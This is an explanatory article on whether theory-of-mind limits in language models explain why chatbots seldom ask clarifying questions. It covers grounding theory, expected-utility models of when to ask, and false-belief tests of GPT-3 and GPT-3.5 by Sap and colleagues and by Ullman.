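# Theory of mind limitations in language models and their effect on conversational grounding

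## What grounding and theory of mind are

Conversational grounding is the process by which people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, goals and feelings to others and use these to predict their behaviour. Psychologists have long studied both in people, and researchers now study them together in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs seldom check what a user means before they answer, and some researchers suspect this is partly because they model the user's mind poorly.

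Suppose someone writes to a careers adviser, "write me a cover letter". The adviser cannot begin yet because she does not know which job the letter is for, who will read it, what the applicant has done before, or what length and tone would suit. She may also want to ask whether a draft exists, whether the applicant has anything awkward to explain, such as two years out of work, and whether they want a finished letter or help writing one. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) count cover letters among the open-ended tasks that people bring to chatbots. They treat a similar request, "write me a resume", as a case where the user will have to go back and forth whatever the model replies, because the first message contains too little information.

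### Common ground and grounding

The adviser and the applicant start with some common ground, which is what both know, believe or have agreed on and each assumes the other shares. For example, both know what a cover letter is, and each can rely on the other knowing it. The job is not yet part of their common ground.

Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, asked how new information enters the common ground. Most theories of the time assumed that a statement becomes common ground as soon as someone utters it, or at least unless the listener shows signs of trouble. Clark and Schaefer thought this assumption was too simple. Suppose Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may not hear. He may hear "She's sleeping", think Ann means Diane, or suppose that Connie is leaving her husband. If Ann simply carries on, she and Bob come to hold different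 beliefs about what they share, and later remarks build on the difference.

Clark and Schaefer divide a contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, a speaker utters something for the listener to consider, and in the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it. In one of their examples, from a collection of recorded British conversations, a man says "how much does Norman get off". The other man says "pardon", hears the question again, and replies "oh, only Friday and Monday". In their view, the first man uttered a question at the start but succeeded in asking it only when he received an answer that fitted the question and did not challenge it.

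Clark and Schaefer rank evidence of understanding, roughly from weakest to strongest, as continued attention, a relevant next contribution, an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a demonstration such as a paraphrase, and a word-for-word repetition. This ranking explains why people do not keep confirming confirmations forever, since each confirmation needs only weaker evidence than the thing it confirms. For example, a speaker reads out a book's number, "F six two", the listener repeats it, the speaker answers "yes", and the listener ends the exchange with "thanks very much".

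An immediate answer is therefore evidence of understanding too. An adviser who starts writing the letter at once lets the applicant believe that the request was clear. If the letter suits the wrong sort of job, the applicant has to find the misunderstanding in it and correct it.

The amount of evidence of understanding people need depends on what they are trying to do. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe the aim of grounding as a mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Someone passing on gossip may settle for a nod, whereas callers to British directory enquiries, who needed every digit, repeated the number they heard more than 70% of the time. Two partners can also set different standards. A father teaching his five-year-old to work a machine may keep testing the boy long after the boy thinks he has understood.

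Checking takes effort, and Clark and Brennan hold that people try to minimise their combined work from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. Asking first does not always reduce that work. A chatbot can produce a draft in seconds, and a job applicant who knows what she wants may find it quicker to correct the draft than to answer five questions. There is more reason to ask first when she cannot tell what is wrong with the draft, or when a mistake would lose her the job.

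The medium also affects grounding. Clark and Brennan observe that people using keyboards and screens cannot time an "okay" precisely and find it harder to hand over the turn than they do face to face, so they try to do more within each turn. A chatbot that answers at length in one turn is doing part of what a person at a keyboard might do, so the fairest comparison is with people who also type.

### Clarification, follow-up, acknowledgement and repair

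Researchers measure grounding by counting grounding acts, which are utterances that build or check common ground. Four of these acts recur in research on chatbots.

A clarification is a question or remark intended to settle what an earlier utterance meant. In another of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, one speaker asks what to do "about uh this boy then", and the other asks "Duveen?" to check who is meant before answering.

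In a follow-up, a speaker takes the earlier utterance as clear and asks for more. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from online emotional support. Someone writes that her friends at work are upset that she is leaving for another job, and the supporter asks, "Are you happy about the new position?" A follow-up can also be a request, as when a user reads a chatbot's story and writes, "Can you make it longer?"

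Clarifications and follow-ups can look alike. The 2023 paper uses a test from the linguists Benotti and Blackburn. If a question sounds awkward with "O.K." in front of it, it is probably a clarification. "O.K., do you mean a letter for a job?" sounds awkward, but "O.K., which job is it for?" sounds natural, so the test classes the second question as a follow-up. A researcher who counted only clarifications would miss that question, even though the adviser would struggle to write the letter without the answer. The annotators who labelled conversations for the 2025 paper by Shaikh and colleagues often disagreed at first about which questions were clarifications and which were follow-ups.

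An acknowledgement, such as "I see", "uh huh", or just "m", explicitly signals understanding. In 2023, Shaikh and colleagues counted only utterances that did nothing except acknowledge. The 2025 paper also counts a chatbot's "I understand. I will write you a story" when the story follows in the same message, so the two papers' acknowledgement rates are not comparable.

A repair corrects a misunderstanding after it becomes apparent. In an example from Clark and Schaefer, a speaker asks who evaluates a property, is told that the building society's surveyor does, and replies, "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market". Clark and Schaefer also count a speaker's mid-sentence self-corrections as repairs, but the narrower sense is the useful one for chatbots because the user usually makes the repair in those conversations.

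All four terms describe what a participant says or writes. Shaikh and colleagues state that they use them for chatbots without implying that a chatbot understands anything. A model that writes "I see" has produced an acknowledgement whether or not it has represented the user's meaning correctly.

### Theory of mind and false beliefs

Theory of mind is harder to observe than a grounding act. Someone who correctly predicts where a friend will look for her keys may be thinking about the friend's beliefs, or may just know where the keys are. Psychologists tell these explanations apart with a false-belief task, in which a participant predicts what someone will think or do when that person's belief no longer matches the facts.

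The best-known version comes from Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* They used a puppet play by Wimmer and Perner to test whether autistic children have trouble attributing beliefs to others, with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome for comparison. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, then moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket. A child who points to the box has reported where the marble is, which Sally has no way of knowing.

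Most three-year-olds get such questions wrong. According to Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, they consistently name the real location, and most typically developing children pass at around five. Psychologists disagree about the cause. Some think young children do not yet distinguish a belief from reality. Others think they do, but fail to set their own view aside because the facts are so salient and the task so demanding. The dispute is relevant to language models, whose wrong answers may also come from either a missing ability or one that the model has but does not apply.

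Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief. A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief. Arslan and colleagues illustrate it with a story in which Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room, and his sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. Murat sees her do it through the window, but Ayla does not notice him. The question is where Ayla thinks Murat will look, and the correct answer is the drawer, even though Murat knows the chocolate is in the toy box. Children start to pass questions of this kind one to three years after they pass the first-order ones.

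A child who answers "toy box" is wrong, but the experimenter cannot tell whether the child was thinking of where the chocolate is or where Murat believes it is, because both are the toy box. Arslan and colleagues gave 72 children aged five and six a modified story, which adds a mother who later moves the chocolate to the TV stand, so that each line of reasoning leads to a different answer. Only 17% of the answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% named the place where Murat believed the chocolate to be, and 29% named the place where it really was. Most of the children who failed had therefore thought about somebody's belief but stopped one step short. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would have hidden this, and the same is true when researchers score a language model.

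Beliefs are also only one kind of mental state. The applicant may want an interview at a particular hospital and believe, perhaps falsely, that a cover letter should repeat the CV. She knows her own work history, which the adviser does not, but she doesn't know what the hospital's recruiters look for. She may also be unsure whether to mention her two years out of work. Not knowing something differs from being wrong about it, as a hiding game in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* illustrates. A child can keep the seeker from knowing where a toy is hidden by removing the tracks that lead to it, or give her a false belief by laying false tracks. Children begin to choose sensibly among such ploys at about age four.

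These states call for different help. The adviser can supply a missing fact, but she has to notice and correct a false belief, and talk through uncertainty about the two-year gap. So a high score on false-belief tasks is weak evidence that a model can tell what a user is unsure of.

### How developers train a chatbot

Developers make a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage in *Olmo 3*, and published the data and code for every stage of their model's training. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer users. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, such a model completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with George W. Bush's name, then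 continues into state governors, gambling law and the calendar. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example answers so that it replies as an assistant would. In preference optimisation, human or AI raters compare whole answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. Many developers now add a round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

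The training method goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by human labellers, trained a second model to score responses to prompts, and then trained the fine-tuned model to get higher scores, which served as its reward. This design affects grounding because each training episode ended after one response. A clarifying question was scored on its own, with no credit for the better response it would have made possible a turn later. Developers have since changed the method. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, included preference data from conversations of several turns when they trained the chat version of Olmo 3.

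### The claim that links the two

Shaikh and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots clarify and follow up far less than people do. In the paper's discussion, they suggest that limits in theory of mind, along with other metacognitive difficulties, "may restrict the ability of models to engage in grounding interactions". In support, they cite Maarten Sap and colleagues (2022) and Tomer Ullman (2023), who reported that language models did poorly on theory-of-mind questions.

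Shaikh and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and none of their experiments measured theory of mind. Sap's group tested OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and Ullman tested its GPT-3.5, from 2022. Both used written questions about people in short scenarios, and neither paper examined whether a model asks users questions. In the same passage, Shaikh and colleagues also suggest a possible cause unrelated to theory of mind. Pretraining text contains so much instructional writing that models may lean towards following instructions before anyone trains them to.

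The conjecture is that models ground poorly because they cannot represent the user's mental state well. This is a capacity explanation, and there are two alternatives. The use explanation is that models can infer the user's mental state when asked about it but do not apply it when they respond. The incentive explanation is that models ground poorly because training rewards answering immediately over asking questions.

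The three explanations lead to different predictions in the cover letter example. If the model can't infer what the applicant is unsure of, it should answer incorrectly when asked about it directly, even after reading her messages. If it can infer this but doesn't use it, it should answer correctly and still write the generic letter. If training incentives are the cause, changing what training rewards should make the model ask more questions, even if it gets no better at inferring what users think. More than one explanation could be true of the same model.

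## Why a speaker might need a model of the listener

The definition of grounding doesn't establish that a chatbot must represent the user's mind to ground well, as the capacity explanation assumes. A telephone operator who reads back every number is grounding, and she needs no view about what the caller believes. How much a model of the listener helps depends on what the speaker has to decide, and a chatbot mainly has to decide whether to ask something before answering.

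### Deciding whether to ask

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and helped schedule the meetings mentioned in it. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails estimated, from the words of a message, the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut used this estimate to decide whether to do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

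Horvitz chose among these by expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, acting without asking is worth p times the value of a wanted action, plus (1 − p) times the value of an unwanted one. Asking is usually worth a little less than doing what the user wanted, and much more than doing what the user did not want. The program should therefore do nothing when p is low, ask when p is middling, and act when p is high. The two thresholds depend on the situation. An appointment window that pops up over absorbing work does more harm, so the program should require a higher p before opening one. A user in a hurry loses more if the program does nothing, so it should act at a lower p.

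The same arithmetic applies to an ambiguous request to a chatbot. Suppose the request has two readings, and the likelier one has probability p. An answer to the right reading is worth 10 to the user, an answer to the wrong reading is worth 2, and a question costs 1 in time and patience. These numbers are invented, but any others would work the same way. Answering at once is worth

10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p.

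Asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, provided the user can say which reading is right. When p is 0.6, answering is worth 6.8, so the chatbot should ask. The two options are worth the same when p is 0.875, and above that the chatbot should answer.

The threshold depends heavily on how bad a wrong answer is. If a wrong draft is easy to fix and still worth 8, answering at p = 0.6 is worth 9.2, which is better than asking. The job applicant who would rather correct a draft than answer questions is in this position. If a wrong answer does real damage and is worth −20, the chatbot should answer only when p is above about 0.97.

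So far the user has always been able to reply, but people often can't. An applicant who asks for a cover letter can say which job it is for. She probably can't say which style the hospital's recruiters prefer, and may have come to the chatbot to find out. Let a be the probability that she can answer the question. If she can't, the chatbot has spent 1 on asking and must still guess. When p is 0.6, asking is then worth

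9a + 5.8(1 − a) = 5.8 + 3.2a,

which exceeds 6.8 only if a is greater than 0.3125. More generally, with these values, asking pays when 8a(1 − p) is greater than 1. With two readings, 1 − p can never be more than a half, so a question that the user has less than a one-in-four chance of answering is never worth asking.

A good question therefore depends on the model's own uncertainty and on its estimate of what the user knows. Errors in either make the model less useful. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to a reading that is right only 60% of the time will answer without asking, and its users will get 6.8 on average when they could have had 9. A model that assumes users know everything about their own problem will ask them questions they can't answer.

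The drawbacks of asking questions are also easy to underestimate. Kim, Wang and colleagues, who worked on Amazon's Alexa, warn in *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding* that asking about every ambiguity would mean too many questions and a worse experience for the user. Shaikh and colleagues add that questions may lead people to disclose sensitive information unintentionally.

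None of this requires much of a model of the user. LookOut needed only the probability that the user had one particular goal, and a few values that users could set themselves. But it also had only one question to ask, and when it was unsure of the date, it could avoid asking by opening the calendar at the most likely week and leaving the rest to the user. A chatbot has to work out what to ask, so it must identify the missing fact and judge whether this user is likely to know it.

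*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) describes a system, Quartet, that separates four places where understanding can fail: the user may not be attending, the system may not have caught the words, it may have the words but miss the intention, or the two may not be engaged in the same activity. In one demonstration, a visitor told an automated receptionist, "I've got a friend up on the third floor", and asked whether it could get the friend. The speech recogniser garbled this, and the system's best guess, with a probability of about one half, was that the visitor wanted directions. Instead of asking him to confirm this wrong guess, the system asked him to repeat his words, because the most likely fault was in recognising them. In another demonstration, the system recognised the user's words clearly, but he kept rejecting its guesses. It asked him to confirm its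 guesses for three turns, after which troubleshooting the whole exchange became the better option.

Paek and Horvitz illustrate these prototypes with sample interactions but do not compare them with a simpler system. The interactions show that a question works better when it addresses the actual source of trouble. Paek and Horvitz built the first probability models by hand, using variables that psychologists had found to matter. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that similar calculations could guide today's chatbots, but a language model would need a source for its estimates of the user, and most of what it learns comes from text.

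### What written text leaves out

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) argue in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* that static text is a poor source for learning to model a listener. By static text they mean news articles, books, encyclopedia entries and other documents that are written for a general audience and make sense on their own.

Writers leave out what they expect readers to know already. Someone writing about a job interview won't mention that the candidate wanted the job, so obvious facts about people appear in a model's training text less often than their importance would suggest. Text also doesn't show why the writer chose those words or which others were available. Sap and colleagues give the example of someone who is asked where Taylor lives and replies, "Somewhere in the U.S." A listener infers that the speaker doesn't know or doesn't want to say, because a speaker who knew and was willing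 to say would have given a more specific answer.

In conversation, people find out at once whether a remark was understood, and they adjust. A language model trained on static text gets no such feedback, because clear and confusing documents both come without any sign of how readers took them. Most text also follows one main character and includes less about what everyone else thinks. GPT-3 answered questions about main characters better than questions about other people, as this would predict, but Sap and colleagues point out that trouble working out who a pronoun refers to could also explain the result.

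They offer all this as speculation, and they did not test it by training models on different kinds of text. Some of it is open to challenge. Novels describe in detail what people think, including their false beliefs and the consequences. The web is full of threads in which people misunderstand each other and say so. A model trained on enough of this text could learn what a vague answer usually implies without ever having given one. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, note that some researchers report more success from models later than GPT-3, although others dispute what the success means. If static text set a hard limit, that improvement would have to come from something else in the later models' training.

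A language model could learn to model its listener in later training, since developers now add conversations and human preferences. Conversations contain questions, answers and repairs, which encyclopedias mostly lack. But conversations still omit what the speakers both know, and may omit more than encyclopedias do, because two people who share a lot can leave more unsaid. A model that learns by imitating transcripts also gets no reaction to its own writing, only a record of how listeners reacted to other people.

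Preference optimisation fills more of the gap. A rater reacts to the model's own words, and each pair of answers includes an alternative that the rater liked less. But the rater is often judging a reply to someone else's request and has to guess what that person meant. A preference between two whole answers also doesn't show which part a reader misunderstood. Sap and colleagues got similar results on their questions about social situations when they replaced GPT-3 with the feedback-trained InstructGPT. This is early evidence that human feedback doesn't supply what is missing, though InstructGPT learned only from single responses. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems involves no listener who could misunderstand, because a program checks the answers.

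Sap and colleagues thought that models might need to learn by interacting, as people do, and proposed combining pretraining on text with feedback from humans or simulated partners. They were cautious about simulations because models trained in them often learned one task and performed poorly outside it.

Training on static text also offers a more direct explanation for why models fail to ask questions. A book's author cannot stop to ask the reader anything, so a model that learns to continue documents will learn to carry on without asking. It might do so even if it understood the user perfectly. The static-text argument, which Sap and colleagues made about theory of mind, would therefore lead us to expect poor grounding with or without a weakness in theory of mind.

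### How much people model each other

Several psychologists doubt that people keep track of each other's minds very much, but the argument so far depends on the idea that people ground well because they do. If the psychologists are right, a chatbot might not need to keep track of its listener's mind either.

*Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (Pickering and Garrod, 2004) gives the most developed version of this objection. It argues that people in conversation come to think about a situation in the same way through a largely automatic process called alignment. Hearing a word or a type of sentence makes a person more likely to use it, and using the same words encourages people to picture the situation in the same way. Once their pictures match, each person can rely on their own and doesn't need a separate one of what the other thinks. In Pickering and Garrod's view, people model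 each other's mental states only when these simpler mechanisms fail, or in special cases such as lying.

Their main example comes from a game in which two players in different rooms look at the same maze. One says he is "two along from the bottom one up". The other asks, "which side?", and then works out that the first player is "one along" and "one up". Many turns later they discover that one of them counts the first box and the other doesn't, and they sort it out in a few short remarks. Neither had to work out the other's method of counting in advance, because they noticed the difference when a description didn't fit.

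Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had earlier reached a related conclusion by considering effort. They treated referring to something as a joint task, in which the speaker can offer a rough description and let the listener ask for more. This reduces the speaker's need to predict what the listener will understand, provided the listener can object quickly and easily. In the maze game, a bad description wasted a few seconds. A chatbot that writes the whole cover letter before the applicant can comment loses most of this advantage, so it has more reason to predict what she needs.

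Horton and Keysar (1996) concluded in *When do speakers take into account common ground?* that speakers first plan what to say without considering the listener, then check the plan against what the two share. The University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Common Ground* describes the experiment. Speakers had to identify a triangle while they could also see a smaller one, which was sometimes hidden from the listener. Calling the target "the big triangle" makes sense only if the listener can see both. Speakers with plenty of time said "big" only in that case, but under time pressure they no longer took account of what the listener could see.

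A later study by Wardlow Lane and Liersch, reported on the same page, makes the effort involved even clearer. When they offered speakers points or cash to keep the hidden object secret, the speakers became more likely to give it away by saying "big".

Brennan and Metzing (2004) object to Pickering and Garrod's claim that "normal conversation does not routinely require modeling the interlocutor's mind". Their reply, *Two steps forward, one step back*, was published alongside the original article and argues that much of the evidence for the claim comes from experiments in which the partners could not really interact. In one, speakers retelling stories seemed to ignore what their listeners needed, but the listeners worked for the experimenter and knew the stories better than the speakers did, so they needed nothing. When Brennan and a colleague ran a similar study with real listeners, the speakers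 adapted to them early in their sentences.

Brennan and Metzing also describe their own experiment on listeners. A speaker and a listener settled on a name for an object, such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either the same speaker or a new one called it "the silver pipe". Listeners were slower to look at the object when the original speaker changed the name, but not when a new speaker used the different name. They had connected the first name with the original speaker, and this connection affected them immediately.

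That is evidence against the view that people take their partner into account only late, as a correction, but it is weaker evidence that they reason about the partner's beliefs. Brennan and Metzing think ordinary memory is enough, without an exhaustive model of the partner. According to the University of Edinburgh page, Horton later found that people recall information more easily when they have associated it with the partner in front of them. Speakers who are only remembering in this way will often seem to be tailoring their words.

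Branigan (2004), in *Full alignment of some but not all representations in dialogue*, raises a different problem. A listener hears the speaker's words directly but has to infer the situation the speaker has in mind, so two people can use the same words but mean different things. A doctor and a patient may talk about "chronic" back pain and leave satisfied, each with a different idea of what "chronic" means. Repeating each other's word makes the misunderstanding harder to notice. Young children playing the maze game also used the same descriptions while picturing the maze differently.

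In another reply, Barr and Keysar say that what Pickering and Garrod call "implicit common ground" is only shared knowledge, because neither person needs to represent that the other has it too. Alignment can explain how two people come to think alike, but not how they know that they do, and the purpose of grounding is for them to know it. Tanenhaus (2004) and his co-author likewise argued that models of dialogue need to represent the separate commitments of speaker and hearer as well as their joint ones.

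The danger Branigan describes is real for chatbots, because a chatbot can easily pick up a user's vocabulary and the user may take that as a sign of understanding. Alignment also helps least when the two sides know different things, and that difference is why most people consult a chatbot. Still, the critics of mind-reading have a point, since people seem to manage most conversations by remembering what the other person has said and seen, and noticing when a reply doesn't fit. A chatbot would do worse if it forgot what its user had told it than if it lost track of what one person thinks another person thinks.

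### Knowing when another perspective matters

If people consider each other's minds only some of the time, they must have some way of telling when to do it. Wagner and colleagues include this decision in theory of mind, dividing a theory-of-mind task into two steps. The first is deciding whether and how deeply to consider someone's perspective, and the second is working out what that person believes. Someone can fail by overlooking a relevant perspective, dwelling on an irrelevant one, or considering the right one but drawing the wrong conclusion.

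Wagner and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who cooperate can get by with very shallow reasoning about each other, because they share goals and norms, while competitors benefit from thinking further ahead. Deeper reasoning takes time and energy, and in a cooperative situation it can also mislead, for instance by making someone suspect harm where none is intended. Most requests to a chatbot are cooperative, so the chatbot usually needs only a simple inference about the user, such as "she hasn't told me which job" or "he may not know this term".

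Wagner and colleagues argue that written tests measure only the second step, since the reader can tell from a question such as "Where will Sally look?" whose belief to consider. To check this, they gave three OpenAI models 100 questions from each of two sets of false-belief stories and asked how many layers of belief each question involved, counting a plain factual question as zero. GPT-4o was right on 92% of the questions in one set and 86% in the other, and on 100% and 92% when it could reason in writing first. GPT-3.5-turbo was right on about half or fewer. Every model scored the same with or without the story, so the wording of the question was evidently enough to identify the layers of belief.

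The result supports their complaint about the tests, but it is weaker evidence about the models, because labelling the depth of a question on request is different from noticing, unprompted, that a perspective matters. The request "Write me a cover letter" contains no hint that the chatbot should consider what the applicant assumes it already knows. A model might answer every question about Sally correctly and still not take the applicant's perspective into account.

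### What the three explanations predict

Looking at the decision to ask a question makes it easier to tell the capacity, use and incentive explanations apart, because each places the fault in a different part of that decision.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | When researchers ask the model what the user knows or wants | What should improve its questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The model misjudges what the user meant or could tell it | It answers wrongly | Better inference about users |
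| Use | The model's estimates are sound but do not affect its reply | It answers correctly, then replies as if it hadn't | Prompting or training it to apply the inference before it replies |
| Incentive | Training has made asking less rewarding than answering | It may answer correctly | Rewarding the result of the whole conversation |

The earlier request, whose likelier reading has probability 0.6, illustrates the incentive explanation. Suppose raters see only the first reply. They give a clarifying question a score of 5, because it hasn't yet helped anyone, and give immediate answers 6.8 on average. Training will push the model towards answering, even if its estimate of 0.6 is exactly right. If raters scored the conversation after the user had replied, the question would earn 9.

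The three explanations should differ in which questions a model asks once its developer rewards asking. If the model can't judge what users mean or know, it will start to question clear requests as well as unclear ones, and will ask people for things they can't supply. If it could judge this all along, most of its new questions should be useful. The number of questions won't show which explanation is right, because it will probably rise under all three.

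Asking the model directly about a user is also an imperfect test. A wrong answer suggests a lack of capacity, but a right one doesn't distinguish the use explanation from the incentive explanation. A right answer may also overstate what the model does unprompted, since the question draws attention to the user's perspective. A better test of the use explanation would be to have the model, without further training, write down what the user probably knows and wants before it replies. If its replies then improve, it had the information and was failing to apply it. If it writes down the right things and still produces the generic letter, a habit that training rewarded is the more likely cause.

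A model trained not to ask questions rarely sees how users would have replied. It therefore gets little practice in judging which questions they can answer, so a lack of incentive to ask may lead to a lack of ability to ask well. A model may also infer a user's goal well but misjudge what the user knows, and have learned from its raters to answer anyway.

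## Tests with written stories: Sap and colleagues, and Ullman

Shaikh and colleagues base their conjecture about theory of mind on experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by Sap and colleagues and by Ullman. The scores are now out of date, but researchers still use the same kinds of story and still disagree about what a wrong answer means.

### GPT-3 on SocialIQA and ToMi

Sap and colleagues used two existing sets of questions. One of them, SocialIQA, has 1,954 questions about everyday social situations, each with three possible answers. In one situation, Aubrey earns extra money over the summer by babysitting Tracy's children, and the question is what Tracy will want to do next. The right answer is to let Aubrey know that she is appreciated, but GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which is what Aubrey might want.

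Sap and colleagues counted whichever of the three answers GPT-3 gave the highest probability as its choice. They first showed it up to 35 solved questions of the same kind. The largest version of GPT-3 reached 55% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, and people scored over 30 points higher than GPT-3. GPT-3 did 5 to 15 points worse on questions about secondary characters than about the main character, and it often answered for the wrong person, as it did with Aubrey and Tracy.

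Some SocialIQA questions have debatable answers. When Kai gives Ash some bread for a sandwich, the options for how Kai feels afterwards include "glad they helped" and "good they get something to eat". A model could lose points on such a question without misunderstanding how anyone feels. But people faced the same options, so this can't account for the 30-point gap between models and people.

ToMi is closer to the Sally and Anne test. A program writes the stories by picking people, an object and containers at random, and adds irrelevant remarks such as who likes pumpkins. In one story, James and Jackson are in a playroom where the beans are in a treasure chest. James leaves, and Jackson moves the beans to the pantry. When asked where James will look for the beans, GPT-3 chose the pantry, but the right answer is the treasure chest. Every question offers the old location and the new one, so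 guessing scores 50%.

Of the 1,861 ToMi questions, 519 were about where the object was at the beginning or end of the story. GPT-3 got 90–100% of these right, so it could evidently follow the stories. The other 1,342 were about where somebody thought the object was, or where one person thought another would look. It got at most 60% of these right.

The right answer in a false-belief story like Sally and Anne's is the object's old location, whereas in a true-belief story the character sees the move, so the right answer is the new location. A model that always names the latest location will get every true-belief question right and every false-belief question wrong, without tracking what anyone believes. GPT-3 tended to do this when given only a few solved examples. As the number of examples grew, its accuracy on true-belief questions rose to a peak at four and then fell, and its tendency to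 name the latest location rose and fell with it. With more than eight examples, it did about equally poorly on both kinds of question.

Since 778 of the 1,342 questions were about true beliefs, always naming the latest location would have scored 58%. GPT-3's best score was only about two points higher.

The program that generated the ToMi stories sometimes marked the object's real location as correct even when the character couldn't have known it. Sap and colleagues removed the stories where they noticed this. The program also put things in odd places, such as bananas in a closet, but Sap and colleagues doubted that this mattered much because GPT-3 answered the factual questions well.

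Sap and colleagues noted that a model with theory of mind should be able to answer the questions in both tests, but that a model using a shortcut might also succeed. Because shortcuts could only have raised GPT-3's scores, they considered its low scores stronger evidence that it lacked theory of mind.

In March 2023, they added results for newer models on 400 random questions, without solved examples. GPT-4 scored 79% on SocialIQA, within ten points of the human score. On ToMi's mental-state questions it scored 59%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, scored 60%. GPT-4's SocialIQA score may partly reflect memorization, because OpenAI had reported that the model's training data included some test items from BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks that contains the SocialIQA questions. The ToMi result is harder to dismiss, because the newer models improved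 on the factual questions but stayed near 60% on the mental-state ones.

### Kosinski's stories and Ullman's alterations

A month earlier, the psychologist Michal Kosinski had reached the opposite conclusion. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), he reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93% of his false-belief tasks and compared the model to a nine-year-old child. Ullman (2023) changed two of Kosinski's stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*.

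In the first story, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It contains popcorn, but its label reads "chocolate", and she can't see inside. Kosinski had GPT-3.5 continue several sentences and recorded the probability of each continuation. After a sentence in which Sam opens the bag and looks in, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. After "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" 99%. He also tested the belief indirectly, with a prompt in which Sam is delighted to find the bag, followed by "She loves eating". The model gave "chocolate" 82%.

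In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes home, not knowing what has happened. GPT-3.5 assigned a 98% probability to John thinking the cat is in the basket, and the same probability to him looking for it there.

Ullman altered each story in four ways and tested GPT-3.5 on the new versions with the same method. In each row of the table, the first figure is the probability of the wrong answer when the sentence was about what the character believes or thinks. The second figure is the probability of the wrong answer when the sentence was indirect, about what Sam loves eating or where John or Mark will look.

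| Alteration | Wrong answer | Belief sentence | Indirect sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | Chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | The first container | 94% | 90% |
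| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | The basket | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | The basket | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The basket | 99% | 54% |

When the bag is transparent, Sam can see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't matter. GPT-3.5 still assigned a 95% probability to Sam believing that the bag is full of chocolate. On the indirect sentence, however, it correctly favoured popcorn, by 58% to 36%. Ullman had first reported both results as failures. He later found that his original text had an extra space before "Sam finds the bag", which alone made "chocolate" the likelier continuation, at 53%. The correction supports his case in one way, since a prediction that depends on an extra space is not robust, but it also shows that GPT-3.5's predictions partly reflected what Sam could see.

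The second alteration is less clear. Sam can't see into the bag or read the label, yet GPT-3.5 gave a 98% probability to her believing it holds chocolate. That is wrong, but "popcorn" would be wrong too. The model has to complete the sentence with a food, and the story mentions only those two. Ullman allowed for this by requiring only that the model not attribute the chocolate belief to her. Still, the right answer is that Sam doesn't know, and a next-word test leaves little room for it. An adviser most needs to recognise this lack of knowledge in an applicant.

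In the last alteration, which changes very little, John and Mark come home together, and the question is about Mark, who put the cat in the box himself. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to Mark thinking that the cat is in the basket. Ullman suggests that the model had been trained on many stories like Sally and Anne's and had learned that people in them look where the object isn't. The wording may have contributed, because the story ends with the statement that the two men don't know what happened in the room while they were away. This is true of Mark only for the time after he left, but a reader could take it to mean that he doesn't know the cat was moved. GPT-3.5 was closer to even on where Mark would look, with 54% for the basket and 43% for the box.

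### One failure against many passes

Ullman thinks a failure on a slightly altered story should count for more than a high average on familiar ones, even if GPT-3.5 passed far more stories than it failed. He gives the example of a machine that gets a hundred questions like 5 × 5 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. It would average 99%, but anyone who has learned to multiply can multiply larger numbers too, so the failure suggests that the machine had memorised the small products.

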